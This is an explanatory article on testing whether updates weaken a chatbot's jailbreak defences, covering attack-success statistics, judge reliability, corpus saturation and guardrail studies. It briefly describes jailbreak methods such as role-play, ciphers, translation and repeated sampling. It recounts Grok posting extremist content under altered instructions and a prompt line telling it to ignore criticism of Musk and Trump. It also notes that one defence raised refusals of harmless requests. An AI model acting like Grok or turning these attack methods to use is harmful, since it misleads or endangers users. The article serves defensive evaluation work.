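A system prompt can weaken a model's safeguards without mentioning safety. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this with a design very close to a replay. They used three attack methods to turn 50 harmful requests into jailbreaks for each of seven open-weight models with no special system prompt. They then sent each model the same jailbreaks under five ordinary system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion. They also set the temperature to zero.

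At least one personality prompt raised the attack success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The largest rise was on Llama-2-7B, where one attack succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) without a system prompt and on 29 (58%) when the prompt described a conscientious person. Personality prompts could also lower the rate. A different attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 54% of the time without a system prompt and 2% under one of the personalities.

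These results would have been hard to predict from reading the prompts. The conscientious personality that added 56 points under one attack on Llama-2-7B added four points under another and none under the third. Park and colleagues also tested role prompts that users had shared online, on a model with an ASR of 14%. A "Philosophy Tutor" prompt raised the ASR by 50 points, and a "Performance Engineer" prompt lowered it by 10. The original description of an agreeable person gave an ASR of 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. A company that replays only part of its corpus after a seemingly minor edit is therefore relying on its ability to predict the edit's effect.

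When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, every model refused all of them under every system prompt. A test with only plain harmful requests would have missed the entire effect, which is a good reason to include jailbreaks in the corpus.

The models in this study are small and mostly old, and the headline figures come from the most extreme of many comparisons. The effect may be much weaker in a current commercial model. But Helm and colleagues found a similarly wide range with a different design. They ran the same 2,622 test prompts on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, under each of 100 system prompts, and the ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Some of this spread may come from the scoring, since one of their judges counts almost any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

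These results also matter for model swaps. Under one attack in Park and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had ASRs of 88% and 90% without a system prompt, but 80% and 38% with the extravert prompt. A supplier's comparison of two models without a system prompt may therefore poorly predict how they compare inside the customer assistant.

An edit meant to improve safety also needs a replay that includes harmless requests. Helm and colleagues tested a simple defence that places one example of an attack and a refusal before each user prompt. Under their keyword judge, models given the version that worked best for them complied with 41% of harmless requests, down from 73%. Successful attacks fell by about as much as unnecessary refusals rose.

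#### The Grok incident of July 2025

A system prompt change can cause harm without a jailbreak. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic and extremist content. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update by xAI at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours.

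One of Grok's instructions was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. xAI said the update led Grok to draw on and amplify existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. It also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to Wccftech.

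If this account is right, a jailbreak corpus might well have missed the problem. Tests on the bare model would have passed, because the model hadn't changed. Even a replay through the complete system would have mostly tested disguised requests for forbidden material, whereas Grok was responding to ordinary posts. Catching the problem would have required test cases that included the surrounding discussion on X, and a judge that looked for hateful remarks nobody had asked for.

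On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. If users were deliberately provoking it, stored prompts that ask for hate speech would have had a better chance of exposing the change. Both explanations could be true, since the same instructions could have made Grok more offensive and easier to provoke. A corpus with many hate-speech prompts might have raised an alarm, but it would have caught the failure that xAI describes only by luck.

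A more suitable test would replay ordinary conversations. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results. The test predicted that the share of replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Detecting such a small change takes a very large number of conversations, but a few hundred ordinary posts might have been enough to reveal a failure as conspicuous as Grok's.

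The incident also shows that a replay needs the right trigger. The fault came from code that ran before the chatbot received its input, so a rule to replay the corpus after every system prompt edit might not have triggered a replay. The customer-assistant company could instead hash the complete set of instructions that reaches the model and replay the corpus whenever the hash changes. Staff must also be unable to bypass this check. After an earlier incident in May 2025, xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify Grok.

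Reading the system prompt can catch problems that no attack prompt would. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line after they pointed it out. People who build jailbreak corpora have no reason to include questions about either man, but a reviewer comparing the old and new prompts would have seen the line immediately.

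### Updating the guardrail

A guardrail can hide a weaker model. Suppose the old model refuses 98% of the stored attacks and the filter stops 95% of the attacks that the model doesn't refuse. The new model refuses only 80%, and the filter stays the same. If the two layers fail independently, the end-to-end ASR is:

- **Old model:** 2% × 5% = 0.1%
- **New model:** 20% × 5% = 1%

The ASR has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but 1% may still look acceptable. With 500 prompts, the company would expect about 0.5 successful attacks before the swap and five after it. With the filter off, it would expect 10 before and 100 after, an increase that would be hard to miss.

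The hidden weakness matters when the filter changes. If a later update reduces the share of attacks that the filter stops from 95% to 80%, the ASR would be 0.4% with the old model and 4% with the new one. The team that updated the filter would probably get the blame, although the earlier model swap caused most of the damage.

Assuming that the model and the filter fail independently is also optimistic, because a cipher that the model can read and the filter can't may defeat both layers. In the example, the new model complies with 90 attacks that the old one refused. If the filter stops only half of those, about 45 more attacks succeed and the end-to-end ASR is about 9% instead of 1%.

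The company can measure the overlap by running the corpus with the filter on and with it off. If the software allows it, letting the filter record its decisions without blocking anything is more convenient. Each prompt then has a model answer and a filter decision, and the company can count the attacks that got past both. It should still do one run with the filter blocking, in case the live connection between filter and model is broken. If an outside supplier operates the filter and won't turn it off, the company can measure only the combined result.

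A test of GPT-5.6's safeguards shows how much results can differ between layers. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's results, a model under one automated jailbreak retained 83.0% of its performance on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when OpenAI disabled blocking. The same attack scored 10.0% before OpenAI added further mitigations and 0% afterwards. The 0% result applies only to that attack and those safeguards.

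System cards often have the opposite limitation. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, so the model has to meet the company's standard on its own. GPT-5.6 performed similarly to earlier models except on gore, where it did worse. ChatGPT adds separate protections against gore for users OpenAI believes are under 18, so the model's score doesn't show what those users would see. A customer that builds on the model without these protections would be more exposed to the regression.

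Replays are least informative when engineers have written a filter update to stop the stored prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined PAIR and an attack that teaches the model an invented code, each with several different settings. For both attacks, even the most successful setting failed on some harmful requests that succeeded under other settings. The paper warns that a defender may block the reported version of an attack while other versions still work. A company could reduce this risk by storing several variants of each attack and hiding some of them from the engineers who write the filter.

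OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. The safeguards can also interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A company that offers a similar fallback should replay the corpus on that model too, since an attack that the safeguards block on the main model might succeed there.

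### Comparing categories instead of totals

After a change, the total score can stay the same even though the model gets much worse in one category. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, o1 and o3 both scored 0.92 overall on a set of difficult harmful requests. But o3 scored 0.82 on threatening hate speech, compared with 0.91 for o1, and 1.00 on instructions for self-harm, compared with 0.85. These were mostly direct requests rather than jailbreaks, but the same can happen with a jailbreak corpus. For example, FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology but not in other domains.

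Score changes in small categories call for some caution. In the same card, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda, where o1 scored 1.00. OpenAI explains that this category had only 30 prompts and that o4-mini correctly refused 28, so the drop came from two answers.

Conley and Chang grouped their single prompts by procedure (the template an attack uses) and by the type of content requested. The procedures with the highest ASR across the 15 models were "Imposter AI" (37.50%), "Soft Paraphrase" (29.21%) and "System Prompts" (27.69%). The leading content types were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They propose that a company hold a release for review if the ASR for any of these six categories rises by more than three percentage points.

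Cisco sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting such rules. The basic idea is still sensible because it focuses on the attacks that work most often and sends a doubtful release to a person instead of rejecting it automatically.

The three-point limit is harder to justify. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the largest margin of error for any model in their single-prompt test, which was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts together, and a single procedure has far fewer. For a procedure with 100 prompts and an ASR of 37.5%, the same formula gives a margin of about 9.5 points. If the customer assistant's corpus had 60 role-play attacks, two more failures would exceed the limit and hold up the release. To avoid frequent false alarms, the company would need a significance test, more prompts or repeated attempts.

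Watching only the top three categories can also miss a regression, because a procedure that rarely works on the old model won't be among them. Its ASR could rise from 2% to 20% without triggering the gate. The company should set limits for all its larger categories, base them on its own results instead of Cisco's averages, and have someone read every new failure in categories too small for a meaningful percentage.

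## Telling a regression from random variation

Suppose 10 of the company's 500 stored attacks succeed against the old assistant and 18 succeed against the new one. The change may have weakened the assistant, but the count could also have risen by chance, because models and judges both vary from run to run.

### Why the same prompt gives different results

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At most temperatures, it picks each one partly at random from the likely candidates, and an early pick affects everything after it. If a refusal and a helpful opening are about equally likely, the first few tokens may decide whether an attack works.

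A temperature of zero removes deliberate randomness but leaves some accidental variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on hardware, software and which other requests the server is handling. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small model twice on 25,282 ordinary test questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Up to 2.8% changed when they switched hardware or serving software. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

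A model's response to the same harmful request can change from run to run. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation came from changing the temperature. Over five runs at a temperature of zero, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

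These figures probably overstate the problem for a company that only records whether an attack worked. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was also concentrated in requests where the rules are unclear. On one model, 89% of the requests involving copyrighted material were highly unstable, but none of those about self-harm were. Larsen tested plain requests rather than jailbreaks, which may behave differently.

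The company can measure how much its results vary by chance by replaying the corpus twice on the old version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. The paper reports 40 null tests on whether small models seek more resources or power than they need. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about three percentage points. A company that sees a three-point rise after editing its system prompt would want to know whether its assistant varies that much without the edit.

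### False alarms and missed attacks

A rule that blocks a release after any successful attack will often block an assistant that hasn't changed. Suppose a corpus has 200 prompts, each with a 1% chance of working on any given run. The chance that none of them works is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the rule blocks the unchanged assistant in about 87% of runs.

In these false alarms, the assistant did give an unsafe answer, but the latest change didn't cause it. Engineers who look for the cause in that change will waste their time, and they may start rerunning the suite until it passes. Each run has a 13% chance of being clean, so they have about an even chance of getting a clean run within five tries without fixing anything.

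A looser limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more regressions. If the company allows up to five failures among the 200 prompts, it blocks the unchanged assistant less than 2% of the time. But if a change doubles each prompt's chance of success to 2%, the weaker assistant still passes nearly 80% of the time. Allowing no failures works best for a small group of critical prompts that almost never succeed. With 80 prompts that each have a 0.1% chance of success, this rule blocks an unchanged assistant in about 8% of runs.

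A single attempt per prompt also misses attacks that work only some of the time. If each independent attempt works with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

| How often the attack works | Chance that one attempt misses it | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 time in 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 time in 100 | 99% | 299 |

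An attacker can retry, so an attack that works one time in ten is a serious weakness. But sending all 500 attacks 29 times would take 14,500 answers per version. The company could instead send only the 80 critical prompts 29 times, for 2,320 answers, and the rest once or a few times.

There is no agreed standard for how many times to try each prompt, and Chishti and colleagues list this as an open question in their work on testing model updates. Larsen recommends one attempt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, based on how often a few attempts give the same majority label as a larger set. At a temperature of 1, one attempt matched the majority label of five attempts 90.3% of the time, and three attempts matched it 94.8% of the time. This measure is useful for describing how a model usually responds, but it is a poor guide to catching rare failures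 because an attack that works one time in ten has a majority label of "refusal".

Repeated attempts also make comparisons between versions more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces this randomness. If an attack works in 1 of 10 attempts on the old version and 4 of 10 on the new one, the company learns more than it would from a single attempt on each.

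### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

A replay sends the same prompts to both versions, so the company can compare the results prompt by prompt. Neither version can do worse just because it faced stronger attacks.

In the example, 10 attacks work on the old version and 18 on the new one. The pairs break down as follows:

| | New version: attack fails | New version: attack works |
|---|---|---|
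| **Old version: attack fails** | 478 | 12 |
| **Old version: attack works** | 4 | 6 |

The safeguards failed on 12 prompts only in the new version and on four only in the old one. The other 484 prompts had the same outcome on both versions, so they don't help show which version is weaker.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 16 prompts whose outcome changed. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each change would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact form of the test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

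*p* = 2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.077

Here C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 prompts out of 16. The factor of two makes the test two-sided, so it also counts equally uneven splits in which the new version does better. If the versions were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7.7% of the time. This *p*-value of 0.077 is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the result is not statistically significant.

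An exact test that ignored the pairing would give a *p* of about 0.18, so pairing strengthens the evidence. Pairing can help much more when successes and failures are closer to equally common. Kübler and colleagues describe a typical case in which accuracy is about 50% and 10% of the scores change between versions. Ignoring the pairing there overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. In the jailbreak example the factor is only about 1.3, because most prompts fail on both versions.

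Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a model has got worse. In the example this halves *p* to about 0.038, which is significant. A one-sided test makes sense for a release gate, but the company has to choose it before seeing the results. If it tests in both directions and reports whichever looks significant, it will raise false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

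The direction of score changes matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues tested several versions of one model that had been compressed to use less precise numbers and so reduce computation. In one version, 8.7% of the scores changed and accuracy stayed the same, while in another, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A rule based on the share of changed scores would have treated the two almost identically.

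McNemar's test assumes that each prompt has one outcome per version and that prompts are independent. Near-duplicate prompts violate the second assumption, and so does counting ten attempts on one prompt as ten prompts. With repeated attempts, the company can calculate each prompt's success rate on both versions and use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that aren't simply pass or fail. The computer randomly swaps the "old" and "new" labels within each pair of rates thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

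### What to do with an uncertain result

A *p* of 0.077 doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe. The results are compatible with no change, but also with a rise of about three percentage points in ASR, from 2% to 5%. The 0.05 significance threshold is also arbitrary, and one more new failure (13 against 4) would have lowered *p* to 0.049.

The next step for the minor categories is to collect more data. The company could replay the whole corpus several more times on both versions, deciding the number of replays in advance. If it keeps adding runs until it likes the result, the *p* value is no longer valid. Rerunning only the 12 new failures on the new version would also be misleading, because some would pass the next time by chance and the new version would seem to have improved.

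The team should also look for a pattern among the 12 prompts. If nine of them are variants of the same role-play, the new version probably has a specific weakness, even though the overall result isn't significant. But checking many categories raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent categories and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. To correct for this, Kübler and colleagues take the category with the most significant decline and compare it with simulations of how large the worst decline would typically be if nothing had changed. In their simulations, this method worked best when only one category had got worse, while pooling all the results worked better when every category had.

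Suppose one of the 12 new failures is case 0117, in which the assistant discloses another customer's address. McNemar's test gives this disclosure the same weight as a rude reply. Testing the case on its own wouldn't help, because the two-sided *p* can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six changed prompts. A team that waited for statistical significance would therefore never block a release over a single severe failure.

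Someone should read the answer to check that the judge was right. If it was, the release stays blocked, and the team can send the prompt 30 times to each version to find out what kind of problem it has:

- **The new version discloses the address 6 times and the old one never does.** A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the change very likely caused a regression.
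- **Each version discloses it about 5 times.** The weakness is an old one, which a single attempt would have missed 83% of the time. Blocking the release doesn't protect customers, because the live version is just as weak, and engineers need to repair both.
- **Neither version discloses it again.** The failure is probably rare, but 30 attempts would miss a 1% chance of disclosure about 74% of the time. An assistant that serves thousands of customers could still disclose many addresses.

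In all three cases the team has a fault to fix. The comparison mostly helps the team decide where to look and whether the old version is safe to keep running in the meantime.

Small categories make these problems worse. The smallest change that Kaplan's set of 35 plain harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving that threshold takes about four times as many independent questions.

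### False regressions caused by the judge

Changing the judge can make identical answers look like a regression. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.1%, but Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and Haiku 8.3%. A team that switched from Llama to Haiku between two replays would see the full-compliance rate rise by about half even if the assistant had not changed.

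Rewording the judge's instructions can have a larger effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one Claude Sonnet judge with 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's answers labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six tested models, much of the variation came from wording changes that kept the structure of the instructions the same. An engineer who tidies up the judge's prompt could therefore easily trigger the release gate.

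The best remedy is to score both sets of saved answers with both versions of the judge. Suppose the company upgraded its judge at the same time as its assistant, and the rise from 10 successes to 18 breaks down like this:

| Successful attacks out of 500 | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old assistant's answers** | 10 | 17 |
| **New assistant's answers** | 11 | 18 |

Under either judge, the new assistant has one more failure than the old one. The other seven additional failures come from switching judges. If the new assistant had one more failure than the old one under the old judge but eight more under the new judge, the judges would disagree about the new assistant's answers in particular, and people would have to read those answers to find out which judge was right.

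If the old judge is no longer available, the company can still score the saved answers from both versions with the new judge. It shouldn't assume that a newer judge is interchangeable with the old one, because *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and colleagues in which upgraded judges were not.

A supplier may also update a hosted judge without changing its name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, checked for this by having every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. The company could do the same with 50 saved answers that people have already labelled, including some difficult ones, since almost any judge will recognise a flat refusal.

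An unchanged judge can label the same answer differently from one run to the next. When Kaplan scored 600 saved answers a second time, 1.5% of the labels changed. Larsen looked at requests for which a model gave exactly the same answer five times. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen used the judge's default temperature of 1, and a lower one might have made the labels more consistent.

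Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes 1% of safe answers for successful attacks, a prompt that never works has about a 25% chance of at least one false success in 29 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attack methods which generate many candidate answers can build up false positives this way and look more effective than they are.

Different judges can give very different success rates for the same model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were found a success for half of them, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Some of the answers without a refusal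 phrase were incoherent text that merely mentioned the subject. This suggests that repeating a request can get past refusals, but that the 100% figure was badly inflated.

A judge that looks for refusal phrases is especially risky when a company replaces its model. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested them on three models. The ASR was 96.0% under the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% under the model judge. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. If a company's old model refused such prompts and its new one misunderstood them, the phrase-matching judge would report a serious regression even though no customer had received anything harmful.

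For the customer assistant, people could read both answers to each of the 16 prompts whose outcome changed, only 32 answers in total, without knowing which version wrote each one. They should also read a sample of the prompts that passed on both versions, because the judge may have missed successful attacks there.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw unsupported conclusions from ASR comparisons. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, produces a certain kind of harmful answer. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

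Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, one with an ASR of 89% and the other with 31%. The 89% attack was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the other was scored on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

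Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. When researchers sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak, 83% worked at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the sophisticated methods add.

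Replaying a fixed corpus against the old and new versions largely meets the condition of conceptual coherence. Both versions get the same prompts, and the company can also keep the number of attempts, the settings and the rule for counting successes the same. The exception is a corpus of attacks that testers developed against the old version, because such a corpus favours the new version. Chouldechova and colleagues would call these direct attacks on the old version but transfer attacks on the new one.

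Replay does less for measurement validity, which depends partly on whether the prompts represent the harm in question. Repeating a prompt doesn't make it more representative. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for prohibited political activity. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt; seven were borderline and two were harmless. A company could replay such prompts for years and get very consistent results that have little to do with safety.

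The judge also has to be equally accurate on both versions, and using the same judge doesn't guarantee this. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is:

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the true ASR is 2% for both versions of the customer assistant, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes on each. The judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of the old version's safe answers and 3% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version explains its refusals at length. The measured ASR would be about 2.3% for the old version and 4.7% for the new one, or about 11 and 24 successes out of 500. McNemar's test might well find this difference significant, because it uses only the judge's labels and can't separate a weaker assistant from a change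 in the judge's errors.

Kaplan is more optimistic, arguing that a judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after the change. That is reasonable for a small edit to the system prompt, which may barely change the style of the answers, but harder to accept for a new model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges become less reliable on jailbreaks or on answers from different models. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case where two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models.

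They recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system. In the example, estimating a false positive rate of 0.5% or 3% with any precision would take several hundred human labels per version. Having people read the roughly 35 answers that the judge flagged would be quicker and would remove the false successes, but it would not recover the one in ten real successes that the judge missed.

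## How a fixed corpus ages and how it is kept useful

Sooner or later, almost none of the company's 500 stored attacks will work on the customer assistant. This can happen for three different reasons.

A rising pass rate may mean that the assistant has become safer. New models tend to resist more of the known attacks, and each release gate gives engineers a reason to fix the remaining failures. When nearly every case passes, the corpus is saturated and cannot measure further improvement.

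Developers may have dealt with the prompts in a fixed corpus rather than the weakness behind them. Public attack sets get into training data, either deliberately or because a developer collected web pages that contain them. Engineers can also tune a filter to recognise the published wording, and FAR.AI has observed that public prompts tend to stop working verbatim. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "false safety", because the model looks secure only on familiar inputs.

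Attackers may have moved to methods the corpus doesn't cover. If the corpus consists mostly of role-plays from 2023 and attackers now hide instructions in documents the assistant retrieves, the assistant can pass every stored case and still be easy to attack.

A pass rate of 99% fits all three explanations, as the first column of this table shows.

| What has happened | Stored attacks | Reworded versions of them | Attacks that use newer methods |
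|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is safer in general | Few work | Few work | Few work |
| Developers trained on or filtered the stored prompts | Few work | Many work | Some may work |
| Attackers have changed methods | Few work | Few work | Many work |

The explanations can also be true together. To tell them apart, the company has to send the assistant something other than the stored prompts.

### How OpenAI replaced a saturated test

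OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) documents a case of saturation. OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. OpenAI concluded that the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" and announced a harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks, made up of long, multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. Most of these conversations are not jailbreaks, but a jailbreak corpus can saturate in the same way.

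The card reports results on both sets for the same models. On the standard set, GPT-5's reasoning model scored slightly below its predecessor o3 on personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. On the harder set, GPT-5's faster model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

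The known jailbreaks in the same card were nearly as saturated. The reasoning model gave safe answers to between 99.5% and 99.9% of them, depending on the category, and o3 to between 98.5% and 99.5%. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with one that uses attackers that adapt over several turns, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described commonly used robustness tests as saturated by the company's latest models.

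OpenAI has since kept using the harder set, the Production Benchmarks. The *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the GPT-5.5 card, the August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 Astra card all report results on it and give the saturation of the standard set as the reason. In October 2025, OpenAI also created new evaluation sets for an addendum that compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model. For jailbreaks, the Astra card includes a fixed set again, alongside the adaptive attackers.

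Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the Production Benchmarks. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the category names. Keeping a test private makes it harder for other developers to train on it by accident, but readers have to trust OpenAI's account of what it measures.

Some parts of the new set also have little room for improvement. These are the shares of safe answers in four of the nine categories in the GPT-5.5 card:

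| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

Harassment prompts can still distinguish a better model from a worse one, but scores on nonviolent illicit behaviour were close to the ceiling from the start. A company should check for saturation in each category, because an overall failure rate of 4% could come from one hard category and nine that no longer measure improvement.

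### The November 2025 guardrail study

The clearest published example of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe. They came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and one was a community version of Meta's LlamaGuard.

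Young sent each model 1,445 prompts, once each, at a temperature of 0.1. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of these, about 800 attacks and about 500 ordinary, harmless conversations. Young's team wrote the other 145 for the study and gave most of them a plausible setting, such as academic research (47 prompts) or corporate security testing (28). A guardrail was supposed to block all but ten of the new prompts. Accuracy is the share of prompts that a model labelled as expected.

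| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 89.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 94.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 95.9% |
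| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but labelled only 49 of the 145 new prompts as expected. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points, so chance can't explain a 57-point drop in accuracy.

Young concludes that guardrails should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and suggests that the two models with the smallest falls may be better choices where new attacks are likely. That suggestion is too generous, because both models blocked about a third of harmless prompts, and a filter that blocked half of everything at random would score about 50% on both groups and show no fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also failed to act as a filter in 11.1% of cases and answered the prompt instead, in one case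 writing a fake news article when the prompt asked for an example.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. At least three other explanations are possible.

The two groups contain different mixes of prompts. Harmless conversations make up nearly 40% of the public group but only 7% of the new one. A guardrail that rarely blocks anything gets the harmless prompts right and the attacks wrong, so its accuracy is lower on the new group even if it wasn't trained on any of the prompts. A rough correction using Young's totals implies that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21% to 22% of the public attacks and 19% to 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public attacks and 29% to 36% of the new ones, so most of its fall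 remains after the correction.

The labels are another possible cause. One of the new "attacks" is a customer's plea for a late refund because her grandmother has died. Another prompt, from a group of borderline cases, asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Nearly all the recorded errors in that group were failures to block. A shop's assistant may need to refuse the refund, but a general harm filter has no obvious reason to flag either message. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed very closely, so the labels are consistent, but the guardrails' makers might not accept them.

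The new attacks may also be harder. A typical public prompt asks outright for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while a typical new one comes from someone who claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into its database. Young notes that the new prompts may be biased towards styles the team expected to succeed. A guardrail that had never seen either group might still do much worse on the new prompts.

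Young also ran five of the guardrails with seven different sets of instructions around the same prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm rather than matching patterns. But a model that had memorised the public prompts would be just as stable, because the prompts didn't change. A better test would be to rewrite the public attacks while keeping each request equally direct. If accuracy then fell sharply, memorised wording would be the likely cause.

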